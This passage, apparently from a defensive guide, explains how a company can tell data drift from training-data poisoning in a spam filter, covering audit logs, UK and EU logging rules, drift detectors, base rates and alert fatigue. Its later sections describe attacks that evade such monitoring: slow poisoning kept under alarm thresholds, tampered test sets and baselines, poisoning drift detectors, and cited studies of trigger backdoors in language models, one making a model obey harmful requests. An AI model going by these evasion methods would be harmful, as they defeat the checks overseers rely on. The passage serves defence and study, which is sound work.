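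The example retention periods in Sotiropoulos' guide range from six months for logs of contributions to an openly available model to one year for a chatbot's records. For a fraud detection system, the period depends on financial regulations.

Keeping logs for a long time conflicts with staff privacy. The guide advises against logging personal data unless strictly necessary, and recommends anonymising or obscuring any that an organisation logs. But the company couldn't trace the Saturday change to a person if the audit log had no way to identify people. It can compromise by giving each employee a code, such as `eng-07`, and storing the list of names separately. Opening the list could require a documented reason and the agreement of two people, perhaps one from security and one from personnel. Under European and British data protection law, the coded entries still count as personal data, because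 the company can link them to names.

The company can also limit what it collects. To trace a label edit, it needs the account, the time and the labels, but not the employee's keystrokes, private messages or breaks. It should tell staff what it logs and who can see the logs. In some countries it also has to consult staff representatives, and in Germany a works council has a say in introducing systems that can monitor employees.

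### What the UK code and the EU AI Act require

Provision 5.2 of the UK's voluntary code of practice requires organisations to have processes and tools to track, authenticate, version-control and secure their assets, including datasets and models. For a fraud detection system, Sotiropoulos suggests restricting changes to approved automated routes and logging all access to sensitive datasets.

Provision 12.1 requires operators of AI systems to log user and system actions so that they can investigate incidents, fix vulnerabilities and show that they comply with security rules. The guide's examples include logs of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), model releases and the contributors to each training iteration. Provision 12.2, mentioned earlier, recommends analysing the logs for unexpected behaviour.

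Article 12 of the EU AI Act is binding, but applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or law enforcement. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify when a system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, and must support monitoring after the system goes on the market. Other articles require providers and users of these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period.

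Article 12 doesn't specifically mention edits to training data. It sets detailed minimum requirements for log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include the period of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. An ordinary spam filter isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the article wouldn't require the mail company to record who changed its labels.

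## Telling poisoning from ordinary drift

An audit log can show who edited a label, but many alerts aren't caused by a suspicious edit. The mail may have changed, or a program that prepares the data may have broken. These changes can lower accuracy and make data look unusual, as poisoning does, and they are probably much more common than poisoning. Before the company looks for a culprit, it needs to know whether the change is in the mail, in the programs that process it, or in the training data.

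### Three kinds of drift

Let $x$ be a message and $y$ its correct label. The mail that a filter receives has a joint distribution, which can be written in two ways:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y).$$

Drift can affect the inputs, $p(x)$, the class shares, $p(y)$, or the relation between input and answer, $p(y \mid x)$. For the mail filter, examples would be:

- Inputs: the company opens an office in Brazil, and a tenth of its mail is now in Portuguese. The filter has learned from very few such messages.
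- Class shares: a large spam network goes offline, and spam falls from 40% to 25% of incoming mail. The remaining spam looks the same as before.
- Relation of input to answer: employees used to mark a parcel firm's notices as spam. The company then signs a contract with that firm, and the same notices become legitimate mail.

Real changes often combine these, and researchers use different names for them. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, call a change in the inputs alone "virtual" drift and a change in the relation "real" drift. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) calls the second kind "concept drift" and notes that it is harder to observe, because the inputs can look the same as before. In the parcel example, the notices arrive in the usual numbers with the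 usual wording, so nobody could detect the change without new labels.

A change in the proportion of spam in incoming mail can alter accuracy even if the filter stays the same. The filter trained after the Saturday change misses 4.2% of spam and wrongly blocks 2.8% of legitimate mail. If spam rose from 40% to 60% of incoming mail, that filter's overall error rate would rise from 3.36% to 3.64%. The trusted test set avoids this problem because it is always half spam.

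Drift is a practical concern for spam filters. *SpamDam* (2024) tested text-message spam filters on later collections of messages and found that they performed worse over time. It also tested untargeted poisoning on the same kind of filter, so a team running one could face both problems.

### Faults in the programs that supply the data

An upstream fault is an error in a program that collects or prepares data for the model. The supplier's switch from miles to kilometres is one example. In the mail filter, a program that counts the links in each message might start returning zero, or a field for message size might change from kilobytes to bytes. The filter then receives different numbers even though the senders haven't changed their behaviour.

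Engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) described many ordinary data faults. At one company, a table's headers weren't always in the same place. At another, data from one region began to arrive less regularly. Swapped columns or a negative age produce obviously bad results, but a few missing values may go unnoticed.

Four of the engineers mentioned labels flipped by accident. One described a large code change that reversed the correct labels. A colleague caught it in code review. The engineer said it would otherwise have been almost impossible to find, because it would have reduced accuracy only slightly. Accuracy alone might not distinguish a mistake like this from the Saturday change.

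*It Comes in Notebooks* (Shome, Cruz and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 13 practitioners, describes a similar problem. One practitioner said that developers at a company had changed a database query without telling the operations team. The pipeline kept running, but the data were wrong and the model slowly got worse. The practitioner estimated the possible damage at close to millions of euros. The company later added automatic alerts for such discrepancies.

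### How drift detectors work

Most detectors either compare two sets of data or follow a model's errors over time.

A two-sample test estimates whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is one that practitioners named when Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 of them. For message length, let $F_1(v)$ be the share of last month's messages with at most $v$ words, and $F_2(v)$ the same share for this month. The test uses the largest gap between them:

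$$D = \max_v \lvert F_1(v) - F_2(v) \rvert.$$

If 50% of last month's messages had at most 100 words but only 44% of this month's do, then $D$ is at least 0.06.

The population stability index (PSI) measures the size of a change instead of testing whether it could be chance. The team divides a feature into ranges and compares the share of messages in each:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i},$$

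where $e_i$ is the expected share in range $i$ and $a_i$ the actual share. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large one.

Suppose that normally 50% of messages contain no links, 30% contain one to three, and 20% contain more. This month the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The index is

$$(-0.1)\ln 0.8 + 0 + 0.1 \ln 1.5 \approx 0.063.$$

By the rule of thumb, this is a small change, although the share of messages with many links has risen by half. The index can also overstate a change. If a range was empty before and now contains a single message, the formula gives infinity, so programs usually replace zero with a small number. With few messages, chance alone can produce a high value. For ten ranges and two samples of 100 messages from the same distribution, the index averages about 0.18.

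Other detectors watch the error rate. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) calculates the share of errors $p_i$ after $i$ labelled examples and its standard error, $s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/i}$. It remembers the values $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$ from the point where $p_i + s_i$ was lowest. In its usual form, it signals drift when

$$p_i + s_i > p_{\min} + 3s_{\min},$$

and gives a warning at two standard errors instead of three. If the lowest point came after 10,000 messages with 3.0% errors, the limits would be 3.34% for a warning and 3.51% for drift.

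DDM can give false alarms early in a stream, even though programs often wait for 30 examples before they apply the rule. A filter with a 3% error rate has about a 40% chance of making no mistakes in its first 30 messages. If that happens, both minimum values are zero, and the next mistake triggers a drift alarm unless the program guards against this.

Adaptive windowing (ADWIN) keeps a window of recent results and compares the average error in its older and newer parts. If the difference exceeds a threshold, it signals drift and discards the older part, so that months of good results don't hide a recent decline. The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) measures the distance between errors, which would normally average about 33 messages for the mail filter. According to Korycki and Krawczyk, this makes it more sensitive than DDM to slow changes but less sensitive to sudden ones.

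All three need correct labels, which may arrive late. An engineer quoted in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar and Garcia, 2024) said that feedback on live results always took at least two weeks. The mail company would have replaced its filter twice in that time.

### Large samples, seasons and many tests

Two-sample tests become more sensitive as the samples grow, and with enough data they detect differences that have no practical importance. The table shows the gap $D$ that sets off a Kolmogorov–Smirnov alert at the 1% level.

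| Messages in each sample | Smallest gap that sets off an alert |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.3 percentage points |
| 50,000 | 1.0 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.23 points |

The mail company receives 50,000 new messages a week, so a test that compares one week with the next would detect a one-point shift in message length, which a few long newsletters could cause.

Statistical tests and the PSI can give very different results for the same change. Suppose 40% of the stored messages had the label "spam" before the Saturday change and 38% have it afterwards. The PSI is about 0.002, far below any usual threshold. In a test that treats the two versions as independent samples of 1,000,000 messages, the drop is 29 standard errors. But the same test would also flag a drop of 0.2 points, which is 2.9 standard errors, at the 1% level, and the spam share could easily move that much in an ordinary week. The company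 should therefore base its limit on how much the share has moved in past weeks rather than on the test's significance level.

Predictable seasonal changes in the data cause false alarms. Every December, employees receive more order confirmations and advertisements that they want, which looks like drift compared with November. Practitioners interviewed by Shome and colleagues usually compared a model's outputs with those of the previous several weeks, which helps reveal a gradual decline but doesn't help identify a seasonal change. The company could also compare this December with last December, although a year-old sample will be out of date in other ways.

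Testing many features adds to the problem. If a team tests 100 independent features at the 1% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

For the company's 200 models, that would be 20,000 tests a week and about 200 false alarms. Dividing the significance level by the number of tests, known as the Bonferroni correction, brings each model's chance of a false alarm back to about 1%. With 50,000 messages in each sample, this raises the gap needed to trigger an alarm only from 1.0 to 1.4 points. Real but harmless changes larger than that will still trigger alarms.

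Features are rarely independent. For example, a message with more words also takes up more storage, so the tests for both features are likely to raise an alarm together. The company would have fewer weeks with false alarms than calculated, but more alarms in each of those weeks.

### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

The company retrains 200 models every week, or 10,400 a year. Suppose that one run in 10,000 uses poisoned data, that the monitoring detects 80% of these cases, and that it raises a false alarm in 1% of clean runs. These are illustrative figures. On average, the company would have about one poisoned run a year, 0.8 correct alarms and 104 false ones. The chance that an alarm is real is

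$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.0001}{0.8 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.8\%.$$

Better detection would hardly change this. A lower false alarm rate would help much more.

| Assumptions | False alarms a year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 104 | 0.8% |
| All attacks detected | 104 | 1.0% |
| False alarm rate of 0.1% | 10 | 7.4% |
| False alarm rate of 0.01% | 1 | 44% |
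| One run in 1,000 poisoned | 104 | 7.4% |

The last row matters because nobody knows how common poisoning is. The company might estimate its false alarm rate from past weeks, but it can only guess the attack rate.

Security teams have the same difficulty with other alerts. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) credits Axelsson with formally describing it as the base-rate fallacy. It also cites measurements from one large security operation, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were connected to real attacks.

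Combining different kinds of evidence helps. Suppose that 2% of clean dataset versions contain a large unapproved edit, compared with 90% of poisoned ones. If the team finds such an edit after an accuracy alarm, the odds of an attack increase 45-fold, raising the probability from 0.8% to about 26%. That figure is probably too high, because it assumes that accuracy drops and unapproved edits are unrelated in clean weeks, when a botched correction can cause both.

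### Alert fatigue in machine-learning teams

People who receive many false alarms eventually stop checking them. In *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, engineers discussed false alerts more than any other problem. One reported usually ignoring most alerts and estimated that 90% needed no immediate action. The same engineer remembered only one alert in years that had required getting up at night to fix something.

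Some companies had tried to reduce the load of alerts. One assigned two people to each on-call shift so that a newcomer could learn which alerts mattered. It was also developing a model to identify the alerts that people usually ignored. Such a model could suppress the rare alert caused by an attack, since it would learn mostly from alerts caused by ordinary problems. None of the engineers said their company had found a good setting for its alerts.

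Naveed and colleagues' survey of a larger group supports these accounts. Practitioners reported alert fatigue and difficulty choosing thresholds, although only about a third of the 91 answered the question about challenges. Neither study measured how many real attacks people missed because of fatigue.

The survey also found that about 40% of respondents took between three days and more than a week to find and fix a problem. The mail company retrains every seven days, so a team that slow might train the next filter on the same bad data before it understood the first alert.

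### Whether an abrupt change means an attack

According to the NSA's joint guidance, a slow change in a model's performance is more likely to come from drift, while an abrupt and dramatic change is more likely to come from an attack. Its reasoning is that drift usually begins with small losses that build up, and attackers often want to do a lot of damage quickly.

This may tend to be true, but abrupt innocent changes are common. The guidance's examples of drift include a change of units and a merger, which can both take effect overnight. Korycki and Krawczyk give the example of a sensor that suddenly breaks. The accidental label flips and the edited database query would also start on a particular day.

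Frequent retraining makes the rule even less useful. Engineers in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* weren't very worried about slow drift, because their models kept learning from recent data. If retraining removes most gradual declines, many of the remaining innocent problems will be sudden. Retraining can also turn a gradual change into a sudden one. Mail that changes a little every day reaches the mail filter's training data in one batch on Sunday. Shankar and Garcia found retraining intervals from an hour to several months, so the same change could look gradual at one company and sudden at another.

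Attacks can be slow, too. An annotator who adds 50 false labels a week causes no sudden drop in accuracy. The Saturday change is abrupt in the data, but accuracy falls by only half a percentage point.

Even if the rule were fairly reliable, most abrupt changes would be innocent. Suppose 80% of poisoned runs and 10% of false alarms showed an abrupt drop. An abrupt drop would then make the odds of an attack eight times higher. In the example with one poisoned run in 10,000, the chance would rise from 0.8% to about 6%. This is a good reason to investigate abrupt changes sooner, but the company would be wrong to dismiss gradual ones.

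### Detectors designed to resist poison

Automatic drift detection can help an attacker. Korycki and Krawczyk describe a system that responds to a drift warning by storing recent examples and training a new model on them. When the detector signals drift, the new model replaces the old one. If the labels on those examples are false, the system quickly adopts a poisoned model. An attacker can also add poison during genuine drift, which makes it harder for the model to adapt.

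Korycki and Krawczyk tried to build a detector that would respond to genuine drift but not to poison. They consider two kinds of attack: corrupting individual examples, for instance by flipping their labels, and adding groups of poisoned examples that resemble a consistent new pattern. The Saturday change is of the first kind. A few hundred similar messages about fake invoices, all labelled "not spam", would be an example of the second.

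Their detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns a compressed description of the data. It works in three steps:

1. The network tries to reconstruct each new example, including its label, from what it has learned. The reconstruction error measures how far the result is from the original.
2. The program averages this error over batches of 25 to 100 examples and calculates how it is changing over time.
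3. A statistical test checks whether the trend up to one batch helps to predict the trend at the next. If it doesn't, the program signals drift.

Two protections are meant to keep poison from distorting the network as it learns. One reduces the influence of extreme examples. The other switches off inputs that appear corrupted according to a model of the noise.

Korycki and Krawczyk tested the detector on 12 data streams, six real and six artificial, each with 1 million to 9.6 million examples. They compared it with five existing detectors, including EDDM, using the same kind of decision tree as the classifier each time. In one experiment, they flipped 5% to 25% of the labels at random. In another, they inserted 10 to 100 artificial groups of 250 examples.

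With 5% or 10% of labels flipped, accuracy fell but remained acceptable with every detector. At higher levels, classifiers with existing detectors often came close to random guessing, but the classifier with the new detector did not decline sharply on any stream, even at 25%. The inserted groups did more damage, and at the highest levels classifiers with existing detectors did worse than random guessing. The classifier with the new detector still performed well. It also did best when only 5% to 30% of the examples had labels. In further tests, limiting extreme examples helped more against flipped labels, while the noise model helped more against inserted groups.

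The result for inserted groups is surprisingly strong, given that a hundred groups contain 25,000 examples, at most 2.5% of any stream. It would be good for someone else to repeat the experiment. The paper's main score, relative loss of robustness, is also inconsistent. Its formula defines it as a loss, but in the tables higher values are better. As printed, the combined formula can't give more than 0.2 for five levels of poison, yet the tables contain values up to 0.95. The new detector also does better on the accuracy curves, so the conclusion doesn't depend entirely on this score.

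The experiments measured how accurate the classifier remained, but not how often the detector mistook genuine drift for poison. The method assumes that poison makes up a small part of the data. A genuine new spam campaign may also begin as a small group of similar messages, and the filter would fall out of date if the detector ignored them. The Alan Turing Institute's *Data Poisoning Detection* warns more generally that poisoned data is difficult to distinguish from legitimate but unusual data. If the company discarded its first Portuguese messages as suspicious, the filter would never learn to handle them.

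Later work has clarified the problem but not solved it. *Learn to Adapt* (2022) applies the distinction between natural and adversarial drift to security data. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that common detectors can miss some kinds of drift. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) reports that attacks on malware classifiers work differently against drift detectors.

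Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, poisoned network traffic from connected devices and recorded when drift detectors raised an alarm. They tested EDDM, DDM and ADWIN with five kinds of classifier that learn continuously. EDDM raised the most alarms, but the number of alarms did not correspond to the amount of poisoned data. With a simple decision tree, it raised 13 alarms on clean data, 13 with 40% of labels flipped and 10 with 100% flipped.

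The tree's accuracy, precision and recall on clean data match those of a model that gives every example the most common label. If the tree did the same, the 13 alarms came from changes in the share of examples in each class. Chance also seems to have had a large effect, since another classifier had 2 alarms in one clean run and 13 in another. The researchers didn't repeat their runs to measure this variation.

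None of the alarms in the label-flip experiments coincided with a flipped label. But when all the training labels were flipped, any alarm during training would have coincided with a flipped label, so the alarms probably came from separate test data. The lack of overlap is therefore weak evidence, but Nwokoye and colleagues' more cautious conclusion, that a drift alarm doesn't prove poisoning, still holds.

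### Comparing two models on two datasets

The company can get a clearer answer with simpler tools. It keeps last week's filter, which cannot have learned from labels that someone changed on Saturday, and compares it with the new one. It scores both filters on the trusted test set and on a newly labelled sample of recent mail. The table gives illustrative results.

| Situation | Old filter, trusted set | Old filter, recent mail | New filter, trusted set | New filter, recent mail |
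|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 97.0% | 96.9% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| The mail has drifted | 97.0% | 94.0% | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| The Saturday change | 97.0% | 96.9% | 96.5% | 96.4% |

If an old filter does badly on recent mail but still does well on the trusted test set, that suggests drift, since neither the filter nor the test set has changed. The training data or code is the more likely cause when a new filter does worse on both datasets and the old one still does well.

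The old filter's score on the trusted set is a check on the test itself, because the same model should give the same answers to the same messages every time. If the score differs from last week's, the model file, the test set or the scoring program has changed, and the team should find out what changed before it relies on the other three scores.

The team could take a random sample of 2,000 messages from the past week and have two people who didn't work on the training labels label each message independently. At ten seconds a message, this would take about 11 hours of work between them. That is slower than using the stored labels, but those may have been tampered with.

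The sample has to be random. Shankar and Garcia found that many engineers add a model's failures to their validation data to prevent similar ones. This is sensible for improving a model, but a sample full of known failures would make even a good filter appear to have drifted.

A sample of 2,000 gives a standard error of about 0.4 points, which is enough to detect the old filter's drop from 97% to 94%, but not to compare the two filters after the Saturday change. If the filters disagreed as often as they did on the trusted test set, 46 answers would change between correct and incorrect, with a net loss of 10. That loss is only about 1.5 standard deviations ($10/\sqrt{46}$). The team would have to use the 10,000 trusted messages for that comparison, and allow for ordinary variation between training runs.

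Drift can lower the new filter's score on the trusted set, because a filter that learns from new mail may get worse at recognising older kinds. In that case, the new filter should do better than the old one on recent mail, and a team that looked only at the trusted set might block a useful update.

An upstream fault can look like drift. If the program that counts links broke on Monday, both filters would receive zeros for this week's mail and do badly on it. The team can check for this by recalculating a few fields from the raw messages. If the fault also replaced the link counts with zeros throughout the stored training data, the new filter would learn to ignore links and do worse on the trusted set too.

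The old filter may also be poisoned. If the false labels had been in the data for two months, both filters would have learned from them, and their results would differ little. The company should therefore keep some older filters, including one from several months ago. An older filter will do worse on recent mail because of drift, but its original score on the trusted set remains a useful reference.

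The recent sample may also contain a different share of spam from the trusted set, so the team should compare error rates separately for spam and legitimate mail.

An attacker could also cause a pattern that looks like drift. When spammers start sending a new kind of message, the old filter does badly on recent mail, whether they are trying to get past this week's filter or to corrupt the next one. The comparison shows that the mail has changed but not why. It also can't distinguish sabotage from an engineer's honest mistake with the same labels.

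## Poisoning that these alerts miss

Some attacks never make the new mail filter look worse than the old one. An attacker can do the damage gradually, limit it to a few chosen messages, corrupt the measurements, or poison the mail before the company collects it. Each method avoids the alerts for a different reason, so each needs a different control.

### Slow poisoning

If a team compares each new model only with last week's, it can miss a large drop in accuracy that builds up in small steps. Suppose an insider adds false labels every week, and the mail filter loses 0.1 points each time. The illustrative figures below leave out random variation.

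| Sunday | Accuracy | Drop since last week | Drop from the fixed baseline | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.9% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 96.8% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 96.7% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 96.6% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.700, alarm |
| 5 | 96.5% | 0.1 | 0.5, alarm | 1.125 |

The weekly drop is only ten test messages, so the comparison with last week's model never triggers an alarm. A fixed baseline of 97.0% with a limit of 0.45 points triggers one on the fifth Sunday, and the cumulative-sum rule, with the same settings as before ($k = 0.075$ and $h = 0.6$), triggers one on the fourth. In practice, random variation could move either alarm by a week or so.

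A moving average is only partly better than last week's score as a baseline. If the team uses the average of the previous four Sundays, the gap never exceeds 0.25 points, so the alarm never goes off. If it uses the previous 20 Sundays, the alarm goes off on the sixth Sunday.

A more patient insider could lower accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points a week. The cumulative-sum rule would then raise an alarm in week 12 and the fixed baseline in week 23. An insider who knew the cumulative-sum rule could keep the total loss below 0.075 points and avoid triggering it except by chance. But a loss of that size is seven or eight extra mistakes in 10,000 messages, so the rule still limits the damage.

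Slow poisoning may be easier to detect from changes to the data than from accuracy. If 20,000 false labels lower accuracy by half a point, lowering it by 0.1 points a week takes roughly 4,000 false labels a week. Someone who made these changes in the stored data would raise the weekly count of label changes from 300 to 4,300, enough to block training under the limits suggested earlier. To avoid this, the insider would have to work much more slowly or add poisoned examples through new mail.

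Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) showed in *ANTIDOTE* how well slow poisoning can work against a detector that keeps relearning what is normal. The detector they studied learned the usual traffic on a large computer network and flagged anything very different, such as the flood in a denial-of-service attack. Each week, it relearned from the previous week's traffic, leaving out whatever it had flagged. The attacker added extra traffic beforehand so that a later flood would look more normal.

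On clean data, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. When the attacker increased the average traffic on the affected links by 5% a week, it missed 50% after three weeks. With increases of 15% a week, it missed more than 70%.

Leaving flagged traffic out of the training data gave little protection. In the slower attacks, the detector rejected only about 5% of the added traffic and learned from the rest. When traffic grew by 15% a week, it rejected more at first, but after about a month it had learned to accept most of the added traffic.

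The slow attacks used simulated traffic that stayed stable from week to week, because the real recordings varied too much for the detector to work consistently. Rubinstein and colleagues argue that stable traffic should have been easy for the detector to handle. It may also have made the attack easier, since *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) points out that ordinary drift can make poison ineffective if an attack takes too long.

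Kravchik and colleagues studied detectors that monitor the sensors in a water treatment plant. The detectors retrained only on readings that had raised no alert, but gradual poisoning could still make them accept a false water level. Lowering the alarm threshold and checking longer sequences of readings made this harder. One of the seven simulated attacks succeeded when the detector modelled two readings at a time, but failed when it modelled 10, 20 or 30. The attacker in these tests knew everything about the detector, which makes the failures more encouraging.

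Rubinstein and colleagues proposed a different defence, an improved detector that measures ordinary variation with medians, which a small number of extreme values can't move far. They report that poisoning had little effect on what the detector learned.

### Targeted poisoning and backdoors

If a backdoor's trigger occurs in one message in a million, a random test set of 10,000 messages has about a 1% chance of including it. Even then, one more mistake would not make the team suspect poisoning.

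A backdoor may also need very little data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and generally gave larger models more text. Poisoned documents in that text trained the models to write nonsense whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

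The attack worked at every model size tested with 250 poisoned documents, but at none with 100. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. A limit on the percentage of suspicious data would therefore become less useful as the dataset grew, because the same percentage would allow more poisoned documents.

To check whether the poison had damaged these models' normal output, Souly and colleagues compared text generated with and without the trigger. The models wrote nonsense after the trigger and coherent text otherwise. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. It still refused such requests without the trigger, and it scored about as well on standard language benchmarks as the same model fine-tuned without poison. Increasing the number of clean examples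 from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

These were simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive later, realistic safety training. When they continued training on clean data alone, a related backdoor gradually weakened. It is also unclear whether 250 documents would be enough for models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

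Targeted poisoning doesn't need a trigger. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2025) describes a simulated attack that replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a popular collection of training text with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors when answering ordinary questions that a patient might ask, but they matched clean models on the public benchmarks that developers commonly use for medical language models. Alber and colleagues suggest checking a model's answers against a database of established medical relationships, which caught 91.9% of the harmful content in their tests.

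The mail filter may need more or fewer than 250 poisoned examples, since it isn't a language model trained from scratch. But 250 extra messages would hardly affect its training time. They would fill half a batch, adding about 1.5 steps over three passes, or three seconds to a 200-minute run. The shape of the training curve may not reveal the poisoning either, as in the earlier MetaPoison experiments.

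If an insider added the 250 messages to a frozen dataset version, the digests would reveal all of them. If an outsider sent them as ordinary mail, the company would have to find them by their content, which it could try to do in two ways.

First, it could build separate test sets for the mail attackers would most like to get through, such as one with 2,000 fake invoices and requests to change bank details. A filter poisoned to accept fake invoices would do badly on this set, even if its overall accuracy hardly changed. The set wouldn't reveal a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

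Second, the team could repeat the earlier check of labels against last week's filter on only the 50,000 new messages, and group the disagreements by sender and wording. Normally there might be about 1,500 disagreements. If the 250 poisoned messages were spam that users had labelled "not spam", there would be about 240 more. The team might mistake the increase for ordinary variation, but would be much more suspicious if those 240 messages shared an odd phrase. This check doesn't work when the poisoned messages are labelled correctly, because last week's filter would probably agree with the labels.

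### Tampered test sets and baselines

A test set with the same false labels as the training data can make a poisoned filter look better than a clean one. Suppose the company refreshes its test set from the stored mail, and 100 of the 10,000 test messages come from one fraudulent supplier. Someone has labelled all that supplier's mail "not spam". The new filter has learned to pass these messages, so the test counts all 100 answers as correct. The old filter still recognises 97 of them as spam, and the test counts those answers as mistakes.

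If both filters are right about 97% of the other 9,900 messages, the new one scores 97.0% and the old one about 96.1%. The team would release the poisoned filter and might mistake its higher score for an improvement.

The old filter's lower score is a clue, because the filter scored 97.0% on the previous test set. But the team could easily conclude that the refreshed test is harder. To prevent this, the team should have people who didn't work on the training data label the new test messages without seeing the stored labels. It should also keep part of the test set permanently unchanged. If scores on the two parts move in opposite directions, someone should read the messages that caused the difference.

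Tampering can also shift the baseline without anyone editing it. In the invented example, the team blocks release when accuracy falls to 96.55%, three standard deviations below average. Suppose the team recalculates the average and standard deviation from the last 20 Sundays, and an insider has lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on four of them. Those four scores would average 96.6%, just above the limit. The recalculated average falls to 96.92%, the standard deviation rises from 0.15 to about 0.22 points, and the limit drops to about 96.26%. The Saturday change, which scored 96.5%, would then no longer block release.

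Calculating the limit from the median score and a median-based measure of variation helps only a little. It would put the limit at about 96.35%, because four bad weeks in 20 are enough to affect the calculation. A fixed limit is safer. The team should change it only with approval from someone outside the group that trains the filter, and should keep the history of scores where that group can't edit it.

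### Attacks on drift detectors

If a team retrains its drift detector on new data, an attacker can try to poison the detector as well as the model. Yang and colleagues tested this on systems that classify software as malicious or harmless. Their drift detector ranks new files by how much they differ from the training data, and analysts inspect the 500 most unusual, which were about 8% of the new files in one of the two datasets. A malicious file gets through only if the classifier labels it harmless and the detector ranks it outside those 500.

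The attacker contributed harmless files that contained a chosen pattern, then added the same pattern to malware. In the same dataset, 100 poisoned files were enough for the classifier, when used alone, to accept between 87% and 100% of the malware with the pattern, depending on how the attacker had designed the pattern.

Fooling the classifier and the detector together was less straightforward, and adding more poison sometimes made the attack less successful. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how some of the detectors worked. These detectors learned a compressed description of each file, detailed enough to reconstruct it. Telling many poisoned files apart required many distinct descriptions, and there was little room for them near the descriptions of typical harmless files. The detectors therefore moved files with the pattern further away, where they looked more unusual.

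This is a side effect of certain designs, so a team shouldn't rely on it for protection. An attacker could simply use fewer files. In the experiment, every file added for retraining was poisoned, but in real use poisoned files would probably be a small part of the new data.

As a precaution, the team can keep an older copy of the detector that never learns from new data and compare its rankings with those of the current one. If the old copy ranks a group of files as unusual and the current one doesn't, the current detector has learned to accept them, perhaps for good reason. As the old copy ages, it will flag more legitimate changes, so the team will occasionally have to replace it with a version trained on data the team has checked. Analysts should also inspect some files at random, since an attacker can't avoid a random sample by making files look typical.

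Even a detector that nobody has tampered with can miss some kinds of drift. Hinder and colleagues studied detectors that compare two periods of data and worked out which changes each design misses. For example, a detector that compares each week with the week before can't detect a pattern that repeats exactly every week, because both weeks contain the same mixture of data.

For example, poisoned mail might arrive every Monday and make up 5% of that day's messages. Once the pattern had begun, the weekly total would stay the same, so comparing whole weeks would not reveal it. The first poisoned week would still differ from the week before, so the attacker would have to introduce the pattern gradually or start before monitoring began.

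A detector that compares recent data with everything before it can miss changes during its initial reference period if the data then settle at that period's average. A detector that tests each feature separately can miss a change in how two features occur together. For example, someone might pair fraudulent bank details with a trusted supplier's name without making either more common overall.

Hinder and colleagues tested their predictions about comparison periods on artificial data, with 500 runs for each combination of data and detector. The results matched in all but one case. They also prove that two detectors used together can miss a change only if each would miss it alone. The mail company could therefore compare single days as well as whole weeks, and choose periods that don't all share the same cycle. This would cause more false alarms, because ordinary mail also differs between Mondays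 and Saturdays.

The same blind spot can be useful. In data from a water network, a detector with one-day periods flagged weekends, when people use water differently. With one-week periods, it mainly flagged the leak the researchers wanted to find.

### Data poisoned before it reaches the company

If mail is already poisoned when it arrives, its digests will still match. The audit log will look normal too, because the import job added 50,000 messages by the approved route and made no unauthorised change.

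Checking the labels may not help either. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the poisoned files were harmless and correctly labelled. The researchers assume that the attacker uploads such files to a public sample-sharing platform, from which the victim collects its training data.

The web is the obvious route for attackers to poison a language model's training data. Souly and colleagues cite the earlier estimate that attackers could change up to 6.5% of Wikipedia, and note that this would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public collection of training text. That is roughly 1,700 times the share that was enough to poison their 13-billion-parameter models. However, the 0.27% is an estimate of how much text attackers could reach, and their changes would also have to get past any filtering of the collected text.

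A company that starts from someone else's model has even less to inspect. If the mail company fine-tuned a downloaded language model to recognise spam, a backdoor might already be in the model's parameters. The company's own data would be clean, and its logs would correctly record no unauthorised changes to that data.

Several controls reduce the risk from outside data, though none removes it:

- **A waiting period.** The company could hold new mail for two weeks before training on it. Users would have time to report fraudulent messages, but the filter would take longer to learn about new spam.
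- **A limit for each source.** No sender or contributor could supply more than a set number of messages. The limit should be a number rather than a percentage, given how few examples a backdoor may need. An attacker with many accounts could still get around it.
- **Independent relabelling.** If 250 of the 50,000 new messages had false labels, a random sample of 300 would have about a 78% chance of including at least one. The team might still mistake it for an honest error.
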